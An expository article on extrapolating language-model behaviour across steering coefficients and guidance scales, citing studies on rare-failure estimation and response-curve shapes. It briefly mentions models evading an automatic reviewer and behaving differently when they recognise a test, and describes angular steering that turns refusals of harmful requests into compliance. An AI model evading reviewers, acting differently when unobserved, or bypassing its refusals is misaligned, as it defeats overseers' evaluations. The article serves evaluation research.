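# Trusting model behaviour inferred for conditions that were never observed

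## What does it mean to infer behaviour at a setting nobody measured?

Steering methods change an AI model's behaviour by adjusting a single number. In some methods the number multiplies a vector added to the model's internal state. In others it sets how far the output moves from one model's predictions towards, or past, another's. Each value gives a slightly different model, which researchers can run to count how often a behaviour occurs. They cannot run it at every value, and at some values the behaviour is too rare to appear in any sample they can feasibly collect. So they measure the rate at some values and infer it at the others. Evaluators use such inferences to estimate the rate of very rare failures, and to guess how a model acts when it does not treat the situation as a test.

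In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, further on secure code (fine-tuning). They tested it on completing one line of Python that checks whether a secret token matches the expected one. The secure answer calls a library function built for this purpose. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failures, both before and after fine-tuning.

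Zero failures in 2,000 attempts puts a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.15 per cent on the failure rate, but no lower limit above zero. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts has about a four in five chance of producing no failures in 2,000. If there are no failures either before or after fine-tuning, nobody can tell from those results whether the fine-tuning helped. Published safety evaluations contain such zeros. Reichherzer and colleagues point to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which lists attempts to get round an automatic reviewer in 0.0 per cent of samples.

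The researchers then built altered versions of the model that reversed the effect of the fine-tuning and continued past the original model until failures were common. The strongest of the four versions they used failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. They plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against the strength of the alteration, fitted a straight line to the four points and extended it down to the original and fine-tuned models. The line's predictions were within a factor of about 2.5 of both true rates, which they knew from a few hundred thousand direct attempts. The four points took only 4,096 attempts in total. The researchers acknowledge that part of this was luck, and that the same line already misses the measured rates two steps above the settings they fitted. This raises the question of what could have justified trusting the line before anyone had made the direct attempts.

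### What the researcher alters and what the judge counts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(u) = exp(ℓ_u) / Σ_w exp(ℓ_w)

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If one token's logit is 7 lower than another's, that token is about 1,100 times less likely, since e⁷ is about 1,100. A rollout is one complete output, made by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating until the model stops.

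The model processes text through a stack of layers to produce logits. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Most steering acts on the residual stream, a long vector at each token position that every layer adds to.

A judge must then decide whether a rollout shows the behaviour. In the Python case, the judge is a parser that looks for the equality test. For vaguer behaviours, it is usually another language model. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered models towards traits such as joy and depression, sampled 32 completions at each strength for 12 prompts, and had Gemma 3 12B mark whether each completion showed the trait.

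An intervention axis is a family of altered models indexed by one number, α, and a setting is one value of α. The response curve is the measured behaviour, usually a rate, as a function of the setting. The observed range is the settings at which the behaviour was measured, and the target setting is the one we want to draw a conclusion about. In the Python case, the line is based on measurements at settings from 3.0 to 4.5, and the targets are 0 (the original model) and −1 (the fine-tuned one).

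The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. It reported how often the model chose the agreeing answer, but its main measure was the gap between the log-probabilities of the agreeing and disagreeing answers. A trend that is straight on one of these scales will generally curve on the other.

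### Three formulas

Activation addition shifts the residual stream h along a fixed direction v, the steering vector:

h ← h + αv

A common way to get v is to average the model's activations over texts that show a trait and subtract the average over texts that do not. The model is unaltered at α = 0, and a negative α pushes it away from the trait.

The logit path leaves the activations alone and works on the scores of two models, M and N, that share a vocabulary:

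ℓ_α = ℓ_M + α(ℓ_M − ℓ_N)

Setting α to 0 gives the original model M, and setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned model N. Values in between mix the two, and positive values go past M, away from N. Suppose the insecure token's logit is 7 below the secure token's in M and 9 below in N. Each unit increase in α then narrows the gap by 2, so the two tokens are equally likely at α = 3.5. For a single choice between two tokens, the gap is exactly linear in α. But a rollout is a long series of token choices, each dependent on the earlier ones, and Reichherzer and colleagues point out that linearity at each token does not in general make the logarithm of the failure rate linear in α. The straight segment in their plot is an observation about that model and that task.

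*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research note from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the same formula, where M is the model after a round of training and N is the model before it. A positive α then exaggerates the effects of that training.

Guidance comes from image generation. Diffusion models make a picture by starting from noise and removing a little at a time, and at each step they predict what to remove. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had one network make this prediction twice, with a label for the desired picture (the conditional prediction) and without it (the unconditional one), and combined the two. In the notation of Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, the combination is:

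γ × conditional + (1 − γ) × unconditional

The multiplier γ is the guidance scale. At 0 the label has no effect, at 1 the model uses the label normally, and above 1 the label has a stronger effect than it would in the conditional model alone. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, extended the method to language models by running the same model with and without its prompt and combining the logits.

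In that form, guidance is a logit path where M is the model with the prompt, N is the model without it, and α = γ − 1. Ho and Salimans wrote their weights as 1 + w and −w, so their w is α here. A guidance scale of 1.5 in one paper and a weight of 0.5 in another can therefore describe the same model.

### Outward, inward and sideways

An evaluator who has measured a model at moderate settings may want to infer how it would behave at stronger ones. That inference assumes that whatever produced the measured trend will continue to produce it. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B towards critical roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge", average sycophancy fell as the steering coefficient rose to 200. At 500, some of their role vectors broke the model, and the "Pacifist" vector left it repeating a single phrase. A trend fitted to the lower settings would not predict this breakdown.

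Inward inference uses settings where a behaviour is common to estimate its rate in a setting where it is rare, often the unaltered model, as in the Python case. It is attractive because counting a rare behaviour directly takes many rollouts. For a given relative precision, the number needed is inversely proportional to the behaviour's rate. Toxicologists have argued for decades about the same step, estimating the harm of trace exposures from high-dose experiments.

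Sideways inference uses a steered model to predict behaviour in a different circumstance, rather than at another value of α. The case that troubles safety evaluators most is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluators cannot easily stage a test that a capable model is sure to mistake for real use. They can instead look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks this recognition, steer against it, and treat the resulting behaviour as evidence of how the model behaves in deployment. For that evidence to be sound, the steered model must resemble the unsteered one in every respect that affects the behaviour, and even a perfectly known response curve would not establish that.

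Researchers can check some approximations of an untrained model by training that model and comparing the two. For example, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) mixes the logits of a model before and after alignment training to approximate models trained with a stronger or weaker penalty for drifting from the original.

Goodfire used a partly trained model to predict how the finished model would behave. After 5 per cent of a training run, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all of 50,000 rollouts. When Goodfire amplified the change that training had made so far, at α = 20, the model complied in 1 rollout out of 25. The finished model, without amplification, complied in 1 out of 100. The amplified model therefore showed a behaviour that the finished model also had, but showed it four times as often. Goodfire offers amplification only as a way to find behaviours,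 and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

Even interpolation, the estimation of a value between two measured settings, needs an assumption. Suppose a behaviour appears in 2 per cent of rollouts at α = 1 and in 5 per cent at α = 2. The rate at α = 1.5 could still be 30 per cent. It must lie between 2 and 5 per cent only if we assume that the rate never falls as α increases from 1 to 2.

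That belief can fail in small ways. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), increasing the magnitude of one neuron's activation setting to 0.4 generally made a model's replies more distant and less warm, but the trend reversed in places. Some such reversals may be sampling noise, but others could be real. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that steering towards a concept makes the probability of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall, even while the concept as a whole keeps becoming more likely. Scores based on one particular word could therefore rise and then fall while scores for the general theme rise steadily.

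Still, interpolation requires weaker assumptions than extrapolation. If a curve only rises or only falls between two measurements, the two measured values set upper and lower limits on every value in between. Past the last measurement, the same assumption gives a limit on one side only, so a rising curve could climb by any amount.

### Monotone, linear and log-linear

A response curve is monotone if the rate never falls as α increases, or never rises as α increases. It is linear if equal steps in α add equal amounts to the rate. It is log-linear if equal steps in α multiply the rate by equal factors, which makes the logarithm of the rate (the log-rate) linear in α. The numbers below are invented.

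| Setting α | Monotone only | Linear | Log-linear | Log-rate (base 10) of the log-linear curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | −4 |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.1% | −3 |
| 2 | 9% | 6% | 1% | −2 |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | 10% | −1 |

All three curves are monotone, so evidence of monotonicity cannot distinguish between them. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) summarises its sweeps with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, so each of the three curves would score 1.

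Evidence that a response is linear is a separate matter. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted straight lines to the response of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it was steered towards moral themes. For care, fairness and sanctity, the line accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence that the model's response is linear within the observed range.

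Neither the linear nor the log-linear curve can continue indefinitely. One more step takes the log-linear curve in the table to 100 per cent, and the next would take it to 1,000 per cent, which is impossible, so a real curve must flatten first. This flattening is called saturation, and Reichherzer and colleagues took their measurements below the saturated range to avoid it. In the other direction, the linear curve reaches zero at α = −1 and then goes negative, while the log-linear curve shrinks without ever reaching zero. Anyone who extrapolates inward along a log-linear curve therefore assumes, before looking at the data, that the behaviour occurs at least sometimes.

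### A unit of α has no fixed size

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the coefficient at which steering reaches half its full effect in ordinary chat. It was 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, 33 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B. Models differ in the typical length, or norm, of their activation vectors, and a push of a given length has less effect on longer vectors, so these figures don't show that Gemma is hundreds of times harder to steer than Llama. Kelkar and colleagues used coefficients of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B and 200 on Qwen 3 32B for the same reason.

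The same steering coefficient moves a model by different amounts under different conventions for scaling the steering vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) compares two widely used recipes for activation addition. One rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours, but not across layers. The other keeps each vector at the length computed from the sampled activations.

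One unit of α on a logit path is the distance between the two models, so the unit is larger when more training separates them. Goodfire used α values of 0.3, 1 and 20 in three case studies.

The scale of α can change even when the model and the vector stay the same. Pinto repeated the measurements with the models working as agents that used tools over many turns. The half-effect coefficient fell from 33 to 21 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2,320 to 1,434 for Gemma-3-12B. It rose from 4.8 to 5.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, but that rise was no longer distinguishable from zero in a stricter analysis. These shifts complicate sideways inference, where an evaluator calibrates α in one circumstance to draw conclusions about another.

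One remedy is to state the push as a fraction of the activation norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer:

relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / (average ‖h‖)

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales the push at every token to the length of the activation there. This changes the push itself, not only how its strength is reported, so a strength of 0.2 is not quite the same as 0.2 without per-token scaling. Even when pushes have the same relative size, models differ in how sensitive they are to them, as *REACT* (2026) notes.

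The other remedy is to measure how much the alteration changes the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of an altered model from the original is the average, over rollouts sampled from the altered model, of the log of the ratio of each rollout's probability under the altered model to its probability under the original. It can be computed without a judge. Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates for six fine-tunes of one base model. The six curves were spread out when plotted against α, but roughly coincided when plotted against KL divergence, even as the failure rate changed about ten-thousandfold. However, the six shared a prompt and a type of failure, and KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction, so two very different alterations can have the same value.

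Changing the scale can also change a curve's shape. A monotone curve stays monotone on any scale that keeps the settings in order, but a linear or log-linear curve stays straight only if the new scale is a linear function of the old one. KL divergence is not a linear function of α, because close to the original model it grows roughly as α squared. Reichherzer and colleagues used KL divergence to decide where to measure, but they drew their line against α because the log-rate looked straight on that scale.

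## How does a language model respond as a steering coefficient grows?

The effect of a steering coefficient depends partly on the vector it multiplies. That vector is usually a difference of means, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues built their theory of steering strength around this method. To steer towards joy, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 joyful texts. For contrast, they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model under study wrote from an empty prompt. They ran every text through the model under study and averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens to get one vector per text. The steering vector v is the average of the joyful texts' vectors minus the average of the contrast texts' vectors.

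The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as English grammar, and keeps every average difference, including accidental ones. If the joyful texts happen to contain more exclamation marks, the vector pushes towards exclamation marks too. At α = 1, the activations move by the whole distance between the two averages.

### A model simple enough to solve

Nobody can derive the response curve of a real transformer by hand, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a much simpler model. Its vocabulary is split into non-overlapping groups of tokens called concepts. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept. A token has the same probability after every context from its own concept, and a lower probability after all other contexts. The model stores a freely adjustable vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, without attention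 or stacked layers. The researchers also assume that training makes the model's probabilities match the data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

In this model, adding αv to a context's vector adds α × M(z) to the logit of each token z. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. It is above zero for tokens in the target concept, and zero or below for all others. The steered probability is:

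p_α(z) = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / Σ_w p(w) × exp(αM(w))

Every logit therefore moves in a straight line at its own speed, as on the logit path. The probabilities cannot do the same, because they must add up to 1. Their rate of change is:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by the token's current probability. A token's probability rises while its M is above this average and falls once its M is below it. As α grows, steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average until it passes the M of almost every token. Most tokens therefore rise in probability to a single peak and then fall, though those with the highest M rise throughout and those with the lowest fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it.

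Suppose a model chooses between three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2α, 2 + α and 4. A and B belong to the target concept.

| α | A | B | C | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.984 |

An evaluator who measures B at α = 0, 1 and 2 finds 0.117, 0.245 and 0.333. A straight line fitted to those values predicts about 0.56 at α = 4, but the actual value is 0.117, the same as with no steering. A line fitted to the logarithms of the three probabilities is even less accurate, predicting a probability slightly above 1.

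The evaluator has little warning that B's curve will turn. B's climb slows from 0.13 in the first step to 0.09 in the second, but a curve levelling off near 0.5 could slow in the same way. B gains on C at a constant rate throughout. The curve turns because A, which starts at 1.6 per cent, grows faster than B, so someone who tracked only B could not foresee the turn.

The last column never turns. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the total probability F of the target concept always increases with α, following:

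dF/dα = F × (1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

If the last bracket were constant, F would follow the logistic curve, the standard S shape, and the log-odds of the concept, log(F/(1 − F)), would be exactly linear in α. The bracket generally varies, and in the example the log-odds rise by 1.19, 1.38, 1.62 and 1.81 in successive steps as A takes over from B. A straight line through the first three log-odds still predicts F = 0.96 at α = 4, close to the true value of 0.98. Extrapolating from the same three settings therefore works well for the concept but is useless for a single word within it.

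If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability under the formula approaches zero at both extremes of α, although the paper's commentary describes it as returning to its unsteered value.

The third result concerns general damage, measured by cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that come next in the training data. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is half of α² times the average variance of M. The increase has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. Damage therefore grows slowly at first and then faster. An evaluator who measures the damage at α = 0.1 and scales it up in proportion to α would estimate ten times as much damage at α = 1. The formula gives a hundred times as much, if it still holds at α = 1.

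### Why a large coefficient erases the prompt

In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit, and all the probability ends up on the tokens with the highest M. Real transformers behave differently because they contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector to a standard length before the next computation uses it.

Suppose we add αv to the residual stream at a middle layer, where v is the steering vector and α is its coefficient. Later layers only add to the stream, so αv stays in it until the end of the network. These layers read a normalised copy of the stream, so their contributions stay bounded however large α becomes. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the original activation and everything later layers add. The final normalisation then removes its length, leaving only the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits converge to fixed values that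 depend on v but not on the prompt.

If an activation has length 100 and a steering vector at right angles to it has length 1, adding the vector at α = 100 turns the activation by 45 degrees. At α = 1,000 the turn is 84 degrees, and at α = 10,000 it is 89.4 degrees. The first 100 units of α change the direction far more than the last 9,000, so a trend from small settings cannot continue at the same pace. The response curve has to flatten at large α, where the model behaves as it would if the vector had replaced the activation and the user's question no longer had any influence.

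### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with about 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using 12 concepts that included evil, lying, joy and mathematics. For each model, they tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and fell in line with the theorem, while a few kept rising. When they steered at early layers, the tokens whose probabilities rose were less related to the concept.

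Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large α, as predicted. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve for whole concepts held up less well. The researchers describe it as true more often than false, with cleaner curves for joy than for lying and less consistent ones on Llama 2. In one failure, when they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the share of completions that the judge marked as evil rose early, dipped, and then rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to include examples of sadness and gloomy imagery that should not count, and most of the early spike disappeared. At least part of the reversal therefore came from how the judge scored the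 completions, not from a change in the model's behaviour.

### Two sweeps that seem to disagree

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, formatting habits, public figures, and misaligned behaviours such as deception. They varied the coefficient from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

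The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the top of the range. For most personas, a straight line fitted to the trait score across the whole range sloped downward, which would suggest that steering towards a trait suppresses it. A minority of behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, kept improving with stronger steering. The location of the peak also depended on the quality of the vector. In a test on the vegan persona, the trait score peaked at lower coefficients with vectors built from few examples than with vectors built from many.

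Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, instead describes responses as monotone up to a collapse point, with a flip in behaviour on the way. The study steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters by adding the vector at every layer, at five strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 times the residual stream's norm. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression towards calm, a separate emotion classifier put the probability of anger at 0.945 at strength 0.01 and 0.041 at strength 0.02. Joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527 over the same step. With no setting in between, we can't tell whether this was a jump or a steep slope. A line fitted to the settings up to 0.01 would give no basis for predicting the change.

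The two results are compatible if the sweeps cover different parts of the same kind of curve. Jeong's sweep starts where the model has hardly changed, so it includes the rise. Bas and Novak start at a coefficient of 1, where some behaviours may already have been close to their peak. Their coefficient multiplies the raw vector, while Jeong's strength is relative to the activation, so the numbers cannot be compared.

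A still narrower range of coefficients can give an almost perfect fit. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) increased the coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps and measured the probability that a model predicts a long time horizon. A logistic curve with two parameters had a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. This shape is expected when the model chooses between two answers and the gap between their logits grows linearly with the coefficient. The fit is strong evidence about coefficients between 0 and 1, but no evidence about a coefficient of 5.

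The choice of metric matters as much as the range of coefficients tested. Jeong's internal measure is the projection of the activations onto the emotion vector. Adding that vector to the activations raises this projection almost by arithmetic, so a monotone curve is weak evidence about behaviour. The emotion classifier is better evidence because it scores the generated text.

Different judges can also produce different curves from the same outputs. At large coefficients, some of Jeong's models produced repetitions such as "contentment contentment". Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. Under that rule the repetition counts as a success, so the curve stays high after the model has broken down. Bas and Novak's judge used a separate rubric for each trait and scored how much the response displayed it. A judge using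 such a rubric would probably give the same repetition a low score, so the curve would fall.

Some apparent reversals are only noise. In *Model vs. User* (2026), steering Llama 70B between two opposed values shifted its answers by 0.19, −0.03 and 0.29 at coefficients of 3, 4 and 5. These differences are small compared with the spread across scenarios, so the dip at 4 is weak evidence of a real reversal. The trend in coherence was clearer in the same experiments. Wherever the text degraded, it degraded more as the coefficient grew.

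### How coherence fails, and how the failure shapes the curve

The coefficient at which a model loses coherence depends on the layer where the steering vector is added. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B malicious system prompts and tried to restore good behaviour by steering. They scaled each vector so that a coefficient of 1 equals the gap between the well-behaved and badly behaved activations. Against a prompt that made the model dismissive, adding the vector worked best at layer 29 of 80. Beyond layer 30, high coefficients severely damaged coherence. A response curve measured at one layer therefore doesn't reliably predict the response at the next few layers.

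A fixed coefficient causes trouble partly because it pushes every token equally, including tokens whose activations are already where the researcher wants them. Herbster and colleagues compared this with two methods that first check each token's position along the steering direction. One moves only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, and moves them to a set target. The other reflects those tokens across the boundary, so the ones farthest from it move the most. Both preserved general ability better than the fixed push did. In conversations of five or ten turns, the fixed push also made the model repeat itself much more, within and across turns. Evaluators who calibrate a coefficient on single replies may miss some of the damage, because it appears only over several turns.

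Researchers often assume that coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) relies on this assumption to compare methods at equal coherence. Its search starts at a coefficient of 5, moves up if the text is more coherent than the target and down if it is less, and halves the interval each time. If coherence dips and then recovers, the search can settle on the wrong coefficient without any sign of error.

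Perplexity, a common measure of text quality, can rise or fall when strong steering makes a model's output break down. It is low when a language model can predict a text well, and researchers often take a high value as a sign of broken text. Jeong compared perplexity at the weakest and strongest steering settings. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 as the output broke down. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6, although that model's output had broken down too. Perplexity fell because the model was repeating the same tokens, which made the text very predictable.

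The measured trend also depends on whether incoherent outputs are counted. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used coefficients from 0 to 20 and discarded degenerate completions before scoring: those that were shorter than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were assigned extremely low probability by the unsteered model. Kelkar and colleagues likewise left degraded conditions out of their sycophancy curves. These exclusions are reasonable for studying a trait in readable text, but they can reverse a trend. Suppose 40 of 100 completions show a trait at α = 1 and none are degenerate. At α = 2, 60 are degenerate and 24 of the other 40 show the trait. The rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent if the degenerate completions are discarded, but falls to 24 per cent if they are included in the total. An extrapolation from the filtered curve applies only to completions that pass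 the filter, and there may be very few of these at high coefficients.

### What an average over inputs hides

Every curve so far averages over many prompts, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at prompts one at a time in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as a model's willingness to be corrected, and steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each multiplier, they recorded the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these values and called its slope the steerability.

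In every set, some questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering towards the trait made the model less likely to choose the answer that shows it. In several sets, almost half the questions did. Some of the variation came from superficial features, such as whether the trait's answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked what predicts these reversals, using 36 such sets and Llama 2 7B Chat. The steering vector is the average, across questions, of the difference between the activations for the two answers. Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector, relative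 to their spread. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Bas and Novak found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict steering success (a correlation of −0.045). These findings need not conflict, because even a large gap does not separate the examples well if they are widely scattered.

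Evaluators have good reason to check Braun's two predictors before they run a sweep. Suppose that for each unit of α, the logit gap rises by 2 units on 60 per cent of questions and falls by 1 on the other 40 per cent. The average gap then rises linearly, by 0.8 per unit of α. If each question keeps moving in its own direction, the rate at which the model shows the trait can never exceed 60 per cent, even though extending the average line would suggest a rate near 100 per cent at a high enough α.

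A smooth average can also hide sudden changes on individual prompts. If the rate of the behaviour on each prompt jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between α = 1 and α = 3, the average rises in a straight line over that range. It then stays at 100 per cent for larger values of α.

Averaging can even make a strong effect look like none. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* describes such a case.

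That 2026 paper found that strong steering can make a model choose one answer letter, whichever option the letter stands for. Researchers routinely swap the letters between options so that they don't mistake a bias toward "A" for a real preference. The effects in the two halves of the data then cancel, and the average effect is close to zero. Saturation was complete at a strength of 0.5, but the researchers had validated their direction only up to 0.25.

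The slope that Tan and colleagues use to summarise the response depends on the range of coefficients. Pinto notes that a ratio between two such slopes changes with the coefficient and breaks down when one of the curves reaches a ceiling. Pinto also measured the response and found that it was not proportional to the coefficient.

### Steering on a circle

Since normalisation discards length, some researchers control the direction of the activations and leave their length alone. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, choose a flat plane within the space of activations. One axis is the steering direction, which in their main experiments is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The other captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. They then rotate the part of each activation that lies in the plane to a chosen angle θ:

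h ← h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ × (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

Here h_P is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The rest of h and the total length of h do not change.

Vu and Nguyen tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 104 harmful requests, at every 10 degrees of rotation. As the angle increased through a full circle, the models changed from refusing to complying and back to refusing. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20 degrees, hedged and then described one at 100, complied openly at 200, and offered advice on responsible websites instead at 300. Rotation in a randomly chosen plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

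Vector addition can only turn an activation towards v or −v, so it covers less than 180 degrees. It also turns different tokens' activations by different amounts, because the activations differ in length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that addition is identical to spherical steering, a form of rotation, if researchers choose the coefficient separately for each token, so that all reach the same alignment with the concept, and then restore the activations' original lengths.

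When the settings lie on a circle, 36 measurements spaced 10 degrees apart cover the full range, so behaviour only has to be inferred in the gaps between them and no outward extrapolation is needed. Behaviour at 360 degrees must equal behaviour at 0, so a curve that rises somewhere must fall somewhere else. A straight or monotone trend can therefore hold over only part of the circle, unless the behaviour is constant.

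Plain rotation keeps the length of the activations fixed, but it still often made Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B incoherent over a wide range of angles. A variant that rotates only the activations already pointing towards the steering direction was more stable, although Qwen2.5 3B still lost accuracy on standard benchmarks between about 160 and 280 degrees.

The circle also makes it harder to draw conclusions about the unaltered model. In that model, different tokens have different angles in the plane. Setting θ gives them all the same angle, so no value of θ reproduces the original model. Rotating every activation by a fixed amount would avoid this, because a rotation of zero changes nothing. But Vu and Nguyen's sweeps set a target angle, so an evaluator can measure every setting without measuring the original model, which is the one people use.

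## What happens when guidance is pushed beyond the model it starts from?

A guidance scale has no upper limit, unlike a steering angle. People generating images routinely set it well above 1, beyond any trained model. Researchers understand the consequences best in image generation, where they have solved some simple cases exactly.

### How guidance extrapolates

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images, in amounts ranging from a trace to enough to erase the image, and train a network to predict the noise. A sampler then uses the network's predictions to turn pure noise into an image. Many current models work on compressed versions of images, called latents, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels. Up to a sign and a scale factor, the network's prediction estimates the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would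 raise its log-probability fastest.

An earlier method, classifier guidance, added a push from a separate image classifier at every sampling step. Developers had to train that classifier on noisy images, and Ho and Salimans raised the possibility that the method did well on classifier-based measures only because its pictures fooled classifiers. Their method needs no classifier. During training, they hide the label on a random share of the examples, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without the label. At each sampling step, they take the prediction made without the label and move it towards the one made with the label by γ, the guidance scale, times the difference between the two.

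Suppose the network predicts 1 for one value in the image without the label and 3 with it. A scale of 0.5 gives 2, which is between the two predictions, while a scale of 3 gives 7, which is beyond both. Training checked the network's own predictions against the true noise, but it did not check the extrapolated value of 7. Errors can also build up, because a guided step may give the network a noisy image unlike any in its training data.

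Users accept this because pictures made at a scale of 1 are often incoherent and match the prompt only loosely. The best scale depends on the measure. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that FID, which compares generated images with real ones as a group, is best at small guidance weights. The Inception Score, which mostly reflects the quality of single images, keeps rising as the weight increases.

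### The density that guidance was supposed to sample

According to a common explanation, guidance samples from a tilted density:

p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ), rescaled so that the total probability is 1

Here x is an image and c is the label. The same expression can be written as p(x|c) × (p(x|c)/p(x))^(γ−1), so tilting favours images that the label makes more likely, and does so more strongly as γ grows. The explanation is tempting because taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers, so the score of the tilted density is the same combination of two scores that guidance uses.

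Guided sampling produces exactly the tilted density in one simple case, where the model generates a single number instead of an image. Without the label, the numbers follow a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. With the label, the mean is μ and the variance is still 1. At guidance scale γ, the tilted density and the distribution of guided samples are both Gaussian with mean γμ and variance 1. If the label moves the mean from 0 to 3, a scale of 10 moves it to 30. A straight line through the means measured at scales 0 and 1 therefore gives the correct mean at every other scale.

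The agreement depends on the equal variances. Bradley and Nakkiran set both means to 0, the variance without the label to 2 and the variance with it to 1. They then solved for the output of two standard samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which adds none after the start. Their formulas give these variances:

| Guidance scale | Tilted density | DDPM output | DDIM output |
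|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

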